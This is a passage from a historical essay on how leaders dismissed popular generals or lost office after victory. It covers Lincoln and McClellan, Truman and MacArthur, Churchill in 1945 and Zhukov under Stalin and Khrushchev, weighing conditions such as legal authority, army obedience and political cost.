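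After Lincoln removed McClellan, officers and men talked openly about mutiny. Scores of officers threatened to resign. General Andrew Humphreys reportedly said he wished the Confederates would get into Washington and drive the abolitionists into the Potomac. Some soldiers argued that the army should march on the capital and demand McClellan's return. On 10 November McClellan rode along the lines past cheering and weeping troops, some of whom said they would advance on Washington if he gave the word.

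At a gathering the night before his farewell ride, McClellan reminded angry young staff officers of their duty to follow orders. He repeated the message to protesting troops as he left on 11 November. On Singh's account of coups, the ride was dangerous because every man there could see how many others felt as he did. McClellan was the obvious person to lead them in acting on that feeling, and he refused to do so.

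Even so, the army was probably not very close to revolt. Generals William Franklin and William Smith welcomed the change, and General John Reynolds wrote to his sister that it "created less feeling than I feared". Resigning in the face of the enemy was a serious offence, and most officers who threatened to resign did not. An officer's letter home, *Nathaniel C. McLean to Mary L. McLean, 11 November 1862*, mentions a rumour that some troops had thrown down their arms, but also that others had contradicted it. McLean found the whole army indignant, but thought that Burnside, the most popular general after McClellan, was a more acceptable replacement than anyone else would have been.

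It is hard to know how much Lincoln feared a revolt. Drake thinks this fear contributed to the delay, and repeats a story in which Lincoln looked out over the army's tents after Antietam and called them "General McClellan's bodyguard". But when Hay brought up a "McClellan conspiracy" in late September, Lincoln would not discuss it and said only that McClellan was doing nothing to make himself "either respected or feared".

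### What the removal cost

In December Burnside attacked Lee at Fredericksburg and suffered about 12,700 casualties, against about 5,400 for the Confederates. His next advance, in January, got stuck in the mud, and Lincoln replaced him with Hooker. Blair had warned that any successor would struggle to handle such a complicated army, and he was right about Burnside. McClellan would not necessarily have done better, since he might not have attacked that winter. One Illinois Republican had worried that people would demand McClellan back if Burnside faltered. Lincoln had brought McClellan back after the defeat in August, but did not do so again.

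The political consequences came later. Crowds in Philadelphia and Trenton cheered McClellan on his way home, as American crowds would cheer MacArthur in 1951. General George Meade predicted that the removal would make McClellan a martyr and put him in the White House. In August 1864 the Democrats nominated McClellan for president on a platform that called the war a failure, a view he did not share. The army learned of his nomination at the same time as it learned that Union troops had taken Atlanta.

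Lincoln won 55.1% of the popular vote and 212 of the 233 electoral votes in 1864. Soldiers in the field gave him about 78% of their votes, 116,887 to 33,748, according to Civil War Months' *The 1864 Elections* (2024). He won about eight in ten soldiers' votes in the western armies and seven in ten in McClellan's old army. These totals leave out some of McClellan's best regiments. The Civil War Monitor's *The Soldier Vote* explains that New York and three other states counted their soldiers' ballots with the civilian vote, so nobody knows exactly how those men voted.

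In an extract from his book *A Republic in the Ranks* published by HistoryNet, the historian Zachery Fry reports that 130 of about 164 regiments in the Army of the Potomac with surviving returns gave Lincoln a majority. Thirty New York regiments split almost evenly, with 3,518 votes for McClellan and 3,500 for Lincoln. Fry estimates that about 32,000 men in the army voted and that two-thirds of them chose Lincoln.

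The soldiers did not decide the popular vote. If every Lincoln voter in the field totals had chosen McClellan, Lincoln would still have led by about 177,000 votes.

The 1864 voting figures do not prove that the men who wept in 1862 had forgiven McClellan's dismissal. By late 1864 the army was largely made up of different men. Only about 28,000 of the roughly 84,000 soldiers who had to decide whether to re-enlist the previous winter did so, and the fighting of May and June 1864 caused some 50,000 casualties. The soldiers were also voting on the peace platform. Colonel Charles Wainwright, an outspoken opponent of Lincoln, said he could not vote for McClellan on that platform, according to the National Park Service's *The 1864 Election*.

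Still, long service did not make soldiers more loyal to McClellan. In a straw poll of one New Jersey company, Lincoln won the veterans by more than two to one, while McClellan carried the new recruits by five votes. Some veterans had turned against McClellan in 1863, when he endorsed a peace candidate for governor of Pennsylvania. Burnside and Hooker campaigned for Lincoln.

Lincoln had prepared for defeat. A few days after the election, he described what he would have said to McClellan if McClellan had won, and Hay wrote it down. Lincoln would have told McClellan that the general now had more influence with the American people than he did, and asked him to raise troops for a final joint effort to win the war.

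### The five conditions

The table compares early September, when Lincoln felt that he had to keep McClellan, with November, when he removed him.

| Condition | Early September 1862 | November 1862 | Apparent importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Met | Met | Perhaps necessary, but it does not explain the change |
| Obedience of the force | Doubtful | Met, with McClellan's help | High |
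| Ready successor | Not met, as Burnside refused | Partly met, as Burnside was willing under pressure but a poor commander | Delayed the removal but did not undo it |
| Political cost | High, with elections coming | Lower, until 1864 | Affected the timing |
| Safe exit | Available | Met | Uncertain |

The officers whom Rable quotes called McClellan's dismissal unjust, ungrateful or mad, and some blamed abolitionists for it, but none disputed Lincoln's right to dismiss him. McClellan's own appeals to the duty to obey orders would have been less persuasive if the officers had doubted that right.

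The importance of a safe exit is harder to judge. McClellan kept his rank, faced no charges and went home to a hero's welcome. He could also challenge Lincoln lawfully by running against him, and after losing he eventually became governor of New Jersey. A general with those prospects has little reason to risk a mutiny. But McClellan told his men to obey before anyone had offered him a nomination, and he might well have done the same if he had expected a much worse retirement.

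## Truman and MacArthur, 1951

Douglas MacArthur had a much stronger claim than McClellan to being a victorious general. In the Second World War he fought his way back across the southwest Pacific to the Philippines, mostly by going around the strongest Japanese garrisons and cutting off their supplies. He accepted Japan's surrender in September 1945 and ran the country for more than five years, with powers so broad that Walker (1967), in *The Truman-MacArthur Controversy*, calls him its de facto ruler. Harry Truman dismissed him from all his commands on 11 April 1951, in the middle of the Korean War. MacArthur handed over command at once, although about two-thirds of Americans thought Truman was wrong.

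### Inchon and the Chinese intervention

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 and soon drove the American and South Korean forces into a corner of the peninsula around the port of Pusan. In September MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, landed troops far behind the North Korean lines at Inchon, and the invasion collapsed. He may have received some credit that belonged to others. Pearlman (2006), in *Truman and MacArthur*, points to figures in an Army history which suggest that the defenders of Pusan had already done far more damage than MacArthur's headquarters realised. (MacArthur called these conclusions "completely unwarranted" when he reviewed the manuscript in 1957.)

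The administration had no such doubts at the time. That autumn Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, admitted there was "no stopping MacArthur now". On 15 October, three weeks before congressional elections, Truman flew to Wake Island in the Pacific to meet the general and pose for photographs with him. When Truman asked about the chances of Chinese or Soviet intervention, MacArthur answered "very little".

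China attacked in strength in late November and drove the UN forces out of North Korea. The defeat badly damaged MacArthur's standing in Washington. Schnabel and Watson (1998), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, find it strange that it had so little effect on his popularity in the country. Meanwhile the administration shifted control of the fighting to Matthew Ridgway, the new commander of the Eighth Army in Korea, and to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Omar Bradley, their chairman, later recalled a feeling that MacArthur had been "kicked upstairs". MacArthur was nearly sidelined, but he kept all his titles and could still talk to reporters.

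In August 1950, Truman considered giving Bradley the command in Korea and leaving MacArthur with only the occupation of Japan, but he thought this would look like a demotion. After Inchon, MacArthur was too successful to remove. Truman still kept him after the Chinese attack, telling the National Security Council that the commander could not "lose face before the enemy". He also did not want to seem to be punishing a general for bad luck.

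### The dispute over a wider war

MacArthur wanted to bomb bases in Manchuria, blockade China's coast and use the Nationalist Chinese troops on Taiwan, whom the Communists had driven from the mainland. Truman wanted to keep the war inside Korea because his government feared that the Soviet Union would join a wider war and that fighting China would leave Europe exposed. MacArthur was entitled to argue for his plan in official messages, and he often did, but his public statements brought him into conflict with Truman.

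| Date | MacArthur's statement | Response in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| August 1950 | Tells a veterans' organisation that America must keep control of Taiwan, and attacks "appeasement" | Truman orders him to withdraw the message |
| 1 December 1950 | Calls the ban on striking Manchurian bases "an enormous handicap, without precedent in military history" | Truman orders officials to clear statements on foreign and military policy |
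| 13 February and 7 March 1951 | Complains again about the limits on the war | No penalty |
| 24 March 1951 | Offers to meet the enemy commander, and suggests that a wider war would ruin China | The chiefs remind him of the December order |
| 5 April 1951 | Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House, reads out a letter from him | Truman calls in his advisers |

MacArthur's statement of 24 March did the most diplomatic damage. Four days earlier, the Joint Chiefs had told him that Truman would soon announce that the UN was ready to discuss a settlement. MacArthur then published his own offer and warned that attacks on China's coast and interior would put China at risk of "imminent military collapse". Allied governments asked whether American policy had changed, and Truman dropped his announcement. MacArthur later described the statement as a routine communiqué and noted that he had twice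 called on the enemy to surrender without complaint from Washington.

Truman called this insubordination, but the December order was weaker than that suggests. It required officials to clear statements with the State or Defense Department, but Pearlman points out that the Pentagon followed it with a message saying the intent was not to prohibit speeches "on suitable occasions". Truman also let several breaches pass without penalty, so MacArthur may have concluded that the order was not very serious. Feaver's account of shirking would lead us to expect such breaches from an officer who thinks his employers are unlikely to punish him.

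Accounts differ on what finally made Truman dismiss MacArthur. In his memoirs, Truman wrote that MacArthur's statement of 24 March had left him no choice. Pearlman considers this a myth that Truman began to spread within weeks of the dismissal. In his diary for 6 April, Truman wrote of the letter to Martin, "This looks like the last straw" (Truman Library, 1951).

The letter contained little new. It endorsed Martin's wish to use the Nationalist troops and ended with "There is no substitute for victory." But Martin read it out in a speech that called for a landslide Republican victory in 1952. Pearlman argues that Truman, an avid reader of military history, had been afraid of joining the "crazy politicians" who ruined great generals. Once MacArthur looked like a partisan, Truman could compare him to McClellan rather than to those generals, and he did so in front of his staff on 11 April. This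 is plausible, though if the letter was the final provocation, earlier ones mattered too.

### The deliberations of 6 to 11 April

On the morning of 6 April Truman met Acheson, Bradley, his special assistant Averell Harriman and George Marshall, the secretary of defense. Truman had already decided to dismiss MacArthur, but he didn't tell them because he wanted them to recommend it. Acheson, who favoured dismissal, warned that it would bring "the biggest fight of your administration". He thought Truman could survive that fight only with the firm support of his military advisers.

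Harriman wanted to act immediately and said that MacArthur should have been dismissed two years earlier. Marshall asked for time because he worried that an angry Congress might hold up the military budget. According to Schnabel and Watson, Bradley advised against immediate dismissal. According to the chapter *The Relief of MacArthur* in the Army's official history, he said that MacArthur deserved dismissal but that he first wanted to consult Joseph Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff.

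Rank may have contributed to the caution. Bradley had been a major when MacArthur was already a brigadier general, and the chiefs seldom gave MacArthur a blunt order. Marshall and Bradley looked for a milder remedy. They drafted a personal letter to MacArthur but never sent it, and Marshall suggested bringing him home for consultation before Truman made a final decision. Acheson called that the "road to disaster". MacArthur would have arrived in Washington still holding all his commands and with an enormous audience, and Truman would have found it much harder to dismiss him.

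Accounts of the next day contradict each other. Truman wrote in his diary on 7 April that all four men advised dismissal. Schnabel and Watson report that the four recommended waiting until Monday, and that Marshall and Bradley still made no specific recommendation on dismissal. Truman's note is the earlier record, but he badly wanted unanimity and may have thought the four agreed more than they did.

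The chiefs met for nearly two hours on Sunday 8 April and then gave Marshall their opinions one by one. All of them thought that, from a military point of view, MacArthur should go. Bradley later gave three reasons:

- MacArthur was not in sympathy with the decision to limit the war to Korea.
- He had not cleared his public statements as the president had ordered.
- Civilian authority must control the military.

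The Joint Chiefs already had a practical reason to distrust MacArthur. On 5 April they had approved a draft order allowing strikes on air bases in Manchuria if the enemy launched a major air attack on UN forces. They would normally have sent it to him for planning, but they hid it because they feared he would act too soon.

The chiefs did not claim that MacArthur had refused their orders. Bradley said there was "little evidence" that he had, and that a commander must be removed once his superiors lose confidence in him, "whether or not such loss of confidence is justified by the facts". Loss of confidence is easier to establish than misconduct, and relying on it spared the chiefs an argument about exactly what the December order had prohibited.

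On Monday 9 April Truman consulted the Democratic leaders of Congress, as he noted in another diary entry held by the Truman Library. Bradley then reported the chiefs' views, Marshall agreed with them, and Truman announced his decision. Frank Pace, the secretary of the Army, was to tell MacArthur in person in Tokyo, but a communications failure kept the message from reaching Pace in Korea. On the evening of 10 April the White House heard that the *Chicago Tribune* had the story. Truman sent the order straight to MacArthur and had his staff summon reporters for one in the morning. Tokyo radio broadcast the news before the order arrived. An aide heard it and told MacArthur's wife, who told her husband.

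MacArthur immediately had a staff officer telephone Ridgway, and gave that officer the functions of command until Ridgway could fly to Tokyo. His staff were shocked. According to Walker, they had expected a reprimand at most, because they thought nobody would dare do more. MacArthur complained of "callous disregard for the ordinary decencies" but did not delay the handover.

### Public anger

Gallup interviewed Americans about the dismissal between 16 and 21 April. Swift's *Americans Divided on Truman Firing MacArthur* reports that 25% of the general public approved and 66% disapproved. Gallup also polled people listed in *Who's Who in America*, a directory of prominent professionals and business leaders. They approved by 51% to 46%.

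Time reported a lower figure for public disapproval, 62%, also from Gallup. The difference may come from a separate poll or an early count of the same one, and it hardly affects the conclusion. Time also reported that three in five of the people interviewed thought the United States should try harder to make peace with the Chinese, which was nearly the opposite of what MacArthur wanted. If 62% disapproved of the dismissal and 60% wanted more effort for peace, at least 22% must have held both opinions. Some of them may have objected to the dismissal out of general deference to senior officers. Truman could therefore win the argument about the war without persuading the public that he was right to dismiss MacArthur.

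The first reaction to MacArthur's dismissal was furious. The Michigan legislature declared that world communism had won its greatest victory in a decade, and only four senators dared to defend Truman, according to American Heritage's *Truman vs MacArthur*. Some people called for Truman's impeachment. MacArthur addressed Congress on 19 April and then drew the largest parade crowds New York had ever seen. Senators received two million pieces of mail in his favour, according to the Senate's account, *Constitutional Crisis Averted*.

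America's allies were much happier about the dismissal. *U.N. Diplomats' Reaction*, a wire report in the Papers Past archive, describes "obvious relief" at the United Nations, where British and French diplomats had wanted MacArthur gone since November. However, the Army's historians found no evidence that any ally had asked Truman to dismiss him.

### The Senate hearings

The Senate's Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees held joint hearings from 3 May to 27 June. Reporters had to wait outside, but the committees released censored transcripts as they went along. MacArthur testified first, for three days. He denied any insubordination but accepted that the president had the right to remove him.

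MacArthur also claimed that his position and that of the Joint Chiefs were "practically identical". He cited a memorandum of 12 January 1951, in which the chiefs had listed sixteen possible measures against China, including a naval blockade and an end to the restrictions on Nationalist troops. The claim was dangerous for Truman because, if true, it meant that civilians had overruled the entire military leadership during a war.

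Marshall and the chiefs replied that the memorandum was a contingency study they had written when the Chinese seemed likely to drive the UN forces out of Korea. They said that the measures had become unnecessary when the front recovered, and that nobody had vetoed them. Bradley said that MacArthur's strategy would involve the country in "the wrong war, at the wrong place, at the wrong time". Collins, Admiral Forrest Sherman and General Hoyt Vandenberg of the Air Force backed him. According to Time, they also agreed that the administration had bungled the firing and conceded that the country might one day have to widen the war.

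MacArthur weakened his case further with vague answers. When senators asked whether bombing China might start another world war, he said that was not his area of responsibility. Marshall used this answer to argue that a field commander worries about one enemy in one region, while the president and the chiefs have to think about the security of the whole country.

The historian H. W. Brands, who describes the censored testimony in Smithsonian magazine's *The Redacted Testimony That Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired*, thinks it did MacArthur more harm than the published part. Vandenberg told the senators that Korea was already using 80 to 85% of the Air Force's tactical strength. Bradley said the Soviet Union had 35 divisions and about 85 submarines in the Far East. The chiefs also said China was holding back by not bombing the port of Pusan or the American bases in Japan. In their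 view, the limits MacArthur complained about were protecting his own troops.

According to Brands, this testimony led Republicans such as Styles Bridges and Alexander Wiley to ease away from MacArthur, but they never said why because the testimony was secret. His claim is therefore hard to check, and their public conduct suggests otherwise. In August, both men and six other Republicans stated in a signed report that only MacArthur had offered a "positive plan for victory" in Korea.

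The committees issued no formal findings. Richard Russell, the Democrat who chaired the hearings, said that the people had "about made their own report", and the members settled for a short statement about national unity. Yet in some later accounts, including one from the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the joint committee concluded that Truman had acted within his constitutional powers. The same claim appears in the Army's history, in a footnote that lists only Russell and the eight Republicans as members of the committee. The conclusion therefore probably comes from the Republicans' report, which Time's *MacARTHUR. HEARINGS* summarises. The Republicans called Truman's reasons "utterly inadequate" but accepted that the removal was legal. Because they were MacArthur's allies, their acceptance is better evidence of Truman's legal authority than a vote by the Democratic majority would have been.

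### Ridgway and the election of 1952

By the time the hearings ended, the public had largely lost interest. Ridgway deserves some credit for this. He had stopped the retreat from North Korea and was pushing the Chinese back by mid-March, so he was already the more successful general in the current war. The chiefs had earlier chosen James Van Fleet to take over the Eighth Army if Ridgway had to leave it. That spring the army beat off a new Chinese offensive and inflicted heavy losses. Near the end of the hearings, Moscow suggested an armistice.

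Burnside's defeat at Fredericksburg gave McClellan's admirers an argument for bringing McClellan back, but MacArthur's admirers had no similar argument. In Kedziora and Stone's model, a ruler replaces even a good general if a better one is available. Truman probably thought he had a better one by April 1951.

The Democrats had nominated McClellan less than two years after Lincoln dismissed him, and some Republicans hoped to do the same with MacArthur in 1952. Supporters had already promoted him in 1944 and 1948, and both times he had said that he was not a candidate. His chances were poor because many of the people who cheered him did not want the wider war he proposed, the most respected officers in the country had contradicted him, and public excitement about him had faded a year before the vote. Republicans also had another victorious general available in Dwight Eisenhower, who had not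 quarreled with the Joint Chiefs.

### The cost to Truman

Truman's popularity "plummeted" when he fired MacArthur, according to another page from the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Gallup later measured his approval rating at 23% in November 1951 and January 1952, and at 22% in February 1952, the lowest of his presidency.

The dismissal probably cost Truman some support in the spring of 1951, but there is no good way to separate its effect from that of his other problems. He had been unpopular for most of his second term, and his popularity reached its low ten months after the dismissal. During those months the country also had an economic slowdown, labour disputes, corruption scandals and the continuing war in Korea. Slate cites a February 1952 poll in which only 22% of respondents, and 35% of Democrats, expected his administration to succeed in cleaning up corruption. Public anger over the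 dismissal did not force him to reverse it or adopt MacArthur's plan.

Many people also blamed Marshall for the dismissal, and Senator Joseph McCarthy attacked him over this and other matters. The hearings took up much of the Joint Chiefs' time in the middle of a war.

### Civilian control or the chiefs' support

MacArthur's dismissal is often treated as a triumph of civilian control, and good evidence supports that reading. Truman made his decision before the chiefs gave their opinions, and MacArthur obeyed weeks before any of them testified. Even MacArthur's defenders in the Senate accepted the president's right to dismiss him. Bradley told Marshall's biographer in 1957 that civilian authority "is supreme in this country", according to the Marshall Foundation's *Marshall and the Relief of MacArthur* (2018).

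But Truman behaved as if his legal power was not enough. He concealed his decision so that the generals could reach it for themselves. Notes at the Truman Library record that on 20 April he asked his cabinet members to follow Acheson and Bradley when speaking in public. *Constitutional Crisis Averted* argues that the testimony of senior officers fatally weakened MacArthur's case. Bradley refused to tell the senators what he had said to the president on 6 April, and the committees voted to let him keep silent, so they did not hear from him that he had at first advised delay.

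Civilian control seems to explain why MacArthur left, but Truman won the argument that followed largely because the chiefs supported him. If they had sided with MacArthur, he would probably still have obeyed the order, but Truman might have faced strong pressure to widen the war. The two explanations overlap, because the chiefs supported the dismissal partly out of their own belief in civilian control. Still, a president who can safely fire a hero only when other generals agree has less freedom than Feaver and Kohn's "right to be wrong" implies, though Truman never had to test whether he could manage without the chiefs' support.

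| Condition | April 1951 | Apparent importance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Met, and MacArthur accepted it | High, since it kept the dispute to whether Truman was wise |
| Obedience of the force | Met | Probably necessary, but the case hardly tested it |
| Ready successor | Met, by Ridgway and then Van Fleet | High, since there was no defeat to revive MacArthur's cause |
| Political cost | High | Delayed the removal but did not undo it |
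| Safe exit | Met | Uncertain, and probably low |

Duty is a better explanation for why MacArthur gave up his command than the prospect of a pleasant retirement. In August 1950 he had told Harriman that, as a soldier, he would obey any orders from the president. He had also withdrawn his message to the veterans when Truman told him to, after protesting. His exit turned out to be very comfortable, and Truman's announcement praised him as "one of our greatest commanders". But when he gave up his command, he was angry about how Truman had treated him and had not yet seen the crowds or received the invitation to Congress.

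The army's obedience is harder to judge because MacArthur never asked for its support. Some of his Tokyo staff "regarded him as God", one officer recalled, but the troops were in Korea and had been fighting under Ridgway for months. Dismissing MacArthur in October 1950 would have tested the army's obedience more, because his victory at Inchon was recent and no other general in Korea had a comparable reputation.

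## Churchill and Zhukov, removed after victory

Winston Churchill and Georgy Zhukov lost office after Germany had surrendered, whereas Lincoln and Truman dismissed generals during wars. Both Churchill and Zhukov had a strong claim to have helped win the war. British voters removed Churchill in July 1945. Joseph Stalin demoted Zhukov, the best-known Soviet commander, in 1946, and Nikita Khrushchev dismissed him for good in 1957.

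Churchill was an elected war leader, not a military commander. As prime minister and minister of defence, he argued constantly with his generals about strategy, but he led no troops, and the armed forces owed their allegiance to the Crown. His election defeat is therefore good evidence about whether a public will take power away from someone it credits with victory, but very weak evidence about whether soldiers would accept the loss of a commander they admired.

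### The election of July 1945

Britain voted on 5 July, eight weeks after victory in Europe. Labour won 393 of the 640 seats with about 48% of the vote. Churchill's Conservatives won 197 with about 36%, down from 387 seats at the previous election, in 1935. The voting system made the defeat look heavier than it was, since Labour got twice as many seats as the Conservatives with about a third more votes.

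Hardly anyone expected this result, even though Gallup had shown Labour ahead for two years. Stalin had assumed that Churchill would "fix" it, according to *Winston Churchill and the 1945 general election* (Hill, 2026). Polling was still new, and most politicians preferred to trust their intuition, according to *The General Election, 1945* (Bogdanor, 2014). They could also see that people admired Churchill, whose approval rating never fell below 78% during the war.

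The table shows Churchill's personal rating beside his party's support. The approval figures for 1943 and 1944 come from a government survey in MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*.

| Date | Approved of Churchill | Would vote Conservative | Would vote Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 1943 | 93% | 33% | 47.5% |
| January 1944 | 89% | 28% | 45% |
| May 1945 | 83% | 33% | 45% |

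In May 1945, at least half the country approved of Churchill but did not plan to vote for his party. The figures for approval and voting intention come from separate questions, but the gap between them is far too wide for that to explain.

### Credit for the war, votes for the peace

Voters were choosing who should govern next, and most were thinking about domestic problems. In one poll, 41% named housing as the most important issue and 5% named international security. Bogdanor thinks opinion shifted after the Beveridge Report of December 1942, which proposed a national system of social insurance. The coalition government praised the report but would not promise to carry it out. This reminded people of the "homes fit for heroes" that politicians had promised in 1918 and failed to build.

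The Conservatives also had to answer for the 1930s, when they had governed through mass unemployment and tried to appease Hitler. Churchill had opposed appeasement, but he now led the party that had carried it out. Harold Macmillan, a Conservative who lost his seat, said the voters had voted against the ghost of Neville Chamberlain, Churchill's predecessor, not against Churchill.

Labour encouraged voters to separate their admiration for Churchill from their choice of government. Hill describes an open-air meeting in London where the crowd received Churchill warmly while posters nearby read "Cheer Churchill – Vote Labour". In Glasgow, an observer saw a crowd cheer when he appeared, grow subdued when he turned to politics, and cheer again as he finished. On 4 June, Churchill claimed in a broadcast that a socialist government would need "some form of Gestapo". Clement Attlee, the Labour leader,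 replied the next evening by thanking him for showing how different the war leader was from the party leader.

Historians disagree a little about how much damage the Gestapo broadcast did. Toye (2010), in *Winston Churchill's "Crazy Broadcast"*, sees little reason to doubt that it hurt Churchill. Bogdanor says the idea that the broadcast lost him the election is a myth, because 84% of voters had already made up their minds and Labour's lead shrank from 20 points in February to 6 in late June. Both could be right, since the Conservatives might have done slightly better without the speech but started too far behind to win.

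Toye more usefully explains that Churchill, who had led a coalition of all the main parties from 1940 to 1945, wanted to go on looking like a national leader after Labour left it. His manifesto did not mention the Conservative Party. But he had accepted the party's leadership in 1940, and in most of the country people could vote for him only by voting for a Conservative or one of their allies. He therefore had to use the reputation he had earned as the head of a united country to win votes for one party.

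Some people apparently believed that they could vote Labour and still keep Churchill as prime minister. Churchill wrote a newspaper article against this idea in the last days of the campaign, according to Oxford University Press' *Winston Churchill and the media in the 1945 British general election* (2020). He also told troops overseas that they could not vote Labour or Liberal "without voting against me", according to the International Churchill Society's *July election turns out the Conservatives* (2015). Nobody knows how many people believed this, but if many did, the election result is weaker evidence that the public was willing to remove him.

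Sinclair (2004), in *Winston Churchill and the British Public*, doubts that Churchill was still so popular. Her thesis draws on wartime intelligence reports and Mass-Observation, an organisation that recorded ordinary people's conversations. She concludes that his popularity peaked in 1943 and was "exhausted" by 1945, apart from gratitude for his leadership in 1940. Hecklers nearly drowned out his speech at Walthamstow, and someone in Tooting threw a firework at him. In his own constituency, where Labour and the Liberals did not stand, an unknown independent won more than 10,000 votes.

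"Exhausted" seems too strong, because credit for the victory still won the Conservatives many votes in 1945, though not enough to win the election. Sinclair also reports that half of Conservative voters gave Churchill's or the party's war record as their reason, and that even firm opponents of the party felt sorry when he lost. She and Bogdanor agree that the Conservatives would probably have done worse without him.

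Credit for victory had helped more in 1918, when David Lloyd George won an election as the man who had won the First World War. Bogdanor suggests that voters in both years punished the party they blamed for leaving Britain unprepared, the Liberals after the first war and the Conservatives after the second. He doesn't think the 1945 result was a mandate for socialism. *What did ‘the people’ want?*, an article on the public mood in 1945, also disputes the common assumption that the war turned most new Labour voters into enthusiasts.

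Kedziora and Stone's model suggests that skill in war stops protecting a leader once the fighting is over. That fits 1945 fairly well, except that Britain was still at war with Japan and most people expected that war to last at least another year. Hill reports that the Japanese war counted against Churchill with some voters, who thought he would fight on indefinitely and Attlee would end it sooner.

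### Attlee and the handover at Potsdam

Attlee seemed an unlikely successor to Churchill. In a survey of April 1942, which MOI Digital reproduces, 37% wanted Anthony Eden to take over if anything happened to Churchill, 34% wanted Stafford Cripps and 2% wanted Attlee. Before the election, Harold Laski, the chairman of Labour's national executive, wrote to Attlee asking him to resign. Laski pointed out that Churchill had replaced Auchinleck with Montgomery before El Alamein, and suggested that the party deserved a similar change. Attlee replied that he had noted the contents of the letter.

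Attlee was nevertheless well prepared for the work. As deputy prime minister, he had chaired many of the committees that ran the country while Churchill directed the war. The Conversation's *How Winston Churchill lost the 1945 election* notes that he had been responsible for much of Britain's domestic policy, which was what most voters now cared about. His senior colleagues Ernest Bevin and Herbert Morrison had run the ministries of labour and home affairs for most of the war.

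After allowing three weeks for ballots to arrive from servicemen abroad, officials counted the votes in the middle of the Potsdam conference, where Churchill, Truman and Stalin were deciding the future of Germany. Churchill had invited Attlee to join the delegation to show, as PoliticsHome quotes him, that "we were a united nation". The American minutes for 19 July, in the Office of the Historian's *Third plenary meeting, 5 p.m*, list Attlee third in the British party, after Churchill and Eden.

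1. On 25 July Churchill flew home for the results.
2. On 26 July the results came in from the morning onwards, and he resigned that evening. He could lawfully have waited to face the new Parliament. Morrison wanted Labour's MPs to elect a leader before anyone took office, but Bevin told Attlee to go to the palace at once, and the king appointed him.
3. On the evening of 28 July Attlee and Bevin, the new foreign secretary, landed near Potsdam in time for that night's session, according to Berlin Experiences' *The Potsdam Conference*.

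The change of prime minister therefore took a few hours and interrupted the conference for about three days. *What's the context?* (2020), written by government historians, points out that the British negotiating line did not change. The chiefs of staff also kept their posts, so the war against Japan went on under the same officers.

Churchill was hurt but did not dispute the result. When his doctor spoke of ingratitude, Churchill said that the British people had had a very hard time. He was still free to seek office again. He stayed on as Conservative leader, lost again in 1950, and returned as prime minister in 1951, when his party won a majority of seats but fewer votes than Labour.

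### Zhukov's demotion in 1946

Zhukov had commanded the defence of Moscow, taken Berlin and accepted the German surrender there. On 24 June 1945 he rode a white horse into Red Square to inspect the victory parade while Stalin watched from Lenin's mausoleum. He then governed the Soviet zone of Germany until March 1946, when Stalin brought him home to command the ground forces.

The secret police began with Alexander Novikov, who had led the air force during the war. That spring they arrested him on charges that the air force had accepted defective aircraft, and had him sign a statement accusing Zhukov of exaggerating his own part in the victory and criticising Stalin behind his back. Novikov later said that his interrogators had kept him from sleeping until he signed. On 1 June Stalin had the statement read out to a council of senior commanders.

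The marshals at the meeting had many complaints about Zhukov's arrogance, but several refused to call him disloyal. Stalin gave Zhukov's command of the ground forces to Ivan Konev, a wartime rival, and sent Zhukov to the Odessa military district on the Black Sea. In an order to senior officers on 9 June, Stalin accused him of claiming credit for operations he had nothing to do with. The official charge was thus largely about credit for the victory.

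Zhukov lost his place on the party's Central Committee in 1947. In 1948 the police searched his homes and listed large quantities of furs, carpets and paintings from Germany. That year Stalin moved him again, to the Urals. Some of his friends and former subordinates went to prison. The newspapers stopped writing about him, and official histories credited the victory to Stalin.

The accusations, transfers and arrests are well documented, but Stalin's motives are not. Many historians think that he was jealous or afraid of Zhukov, and that the investigations of the air force and of war booty were largely a way to collect evidence against Zhukov. The wording of the June order supports this. But Zhukov did bring home a great deal of property, as did many other Soviet officers, so the case against him had some basis. It is also unclear why Stalin let him live. He may have been reluctant to execute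 a man whom the marshals had partly defended, or wanted to keep a good general in case of another war. In 1952 he allowed Zhukov back onto the Central Committee as a non-voting member.

### His return, and his dismissal in 1957

Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors brought Zhukov back to Moscow as a deputy defence minister. In June he helped arrest Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, and in February 1955 he became defence minister.

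In June 1957 most of the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, tried to remove Khrushchev as party leader. Khrushchev insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could do that. Zhukov backed him and used military aircraft to fly committee members to Moscow, where they kept Khrushchev in office and expelled his main opponents. By several accounts, Zhukov also warned the plotters that the army would not move a tank without his order. The warning would have pleased Khrushchev in June, but it also implied that the next party leader might need Zhukov's permission.

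On 4 October Zhukov sailed for Yugoslavia, and then went on to Albania. While he was away, Khrushchev and his colleagues held meetings with party members in the armed forces and sounded out senior officers. Zhukov flew home on 26 October and went straight to a meeting of the Presidium, which replaced him as defence minister with Marshal Rodion Malinovsky. Two days later the Central Committee met in private, and a series of marshals, including Malinovsky, Konev and Konstantin Rokossovsky, criticised him. The committee then expelled him from the leadership. On 3 November the party newspaper *Pravda* printed an article by Konev that attacked even his war record.

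The leadership accused Zhukov of weakening the party's political work in the army, promoting a cult of himself and setting up a school for saboteurs without telling the Central Committee. He had limited the role of political officers, and the school did exist. He denied any conspiracy, and no convincing evidence of a planned coup has been found. Khrushchev probably feared him after June, but whether Zhukov wanted to rule can only be inferred.

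Sharif tried to dismiss Musharraf while Musharraf was abroad, and failed, probably because he had not won over the corps commanders first. Khrushchev secured the marshals' support before Zhukov came home. Several of them had old quarrels with Zhukov, and at the meeting each could hear that the others would not defend him. According to Singh's account of coups, hearing this should have ended any hope of resistance.

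Stalin and Khrushchev used much the same method to remove Zhukov. Both got fellow officers to accuse him, so that the dispute did not look like one between the party and the army. Both separated him from troops who might have followed him: Stalin posted him to the provinces in 1946, and Khrushchev acted while he was on a trip in 1957. They kept his name out of the press or allowed only criticism. They also let him live, and after 1957 he kept his rank of marshal and received a pension. Zhukov's public reputation began to recover after Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, and he published his memoirs in 1969.

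### Russia and China since 2022

Russian investigative journalists Irina Borogan and Andrei Soldatov argue in an article for CEPA, a policy institute, that Vladimir Putin fears popular generals and that Russia's security services still remember Zhukov. They give two main examples from the war in Ukraine.

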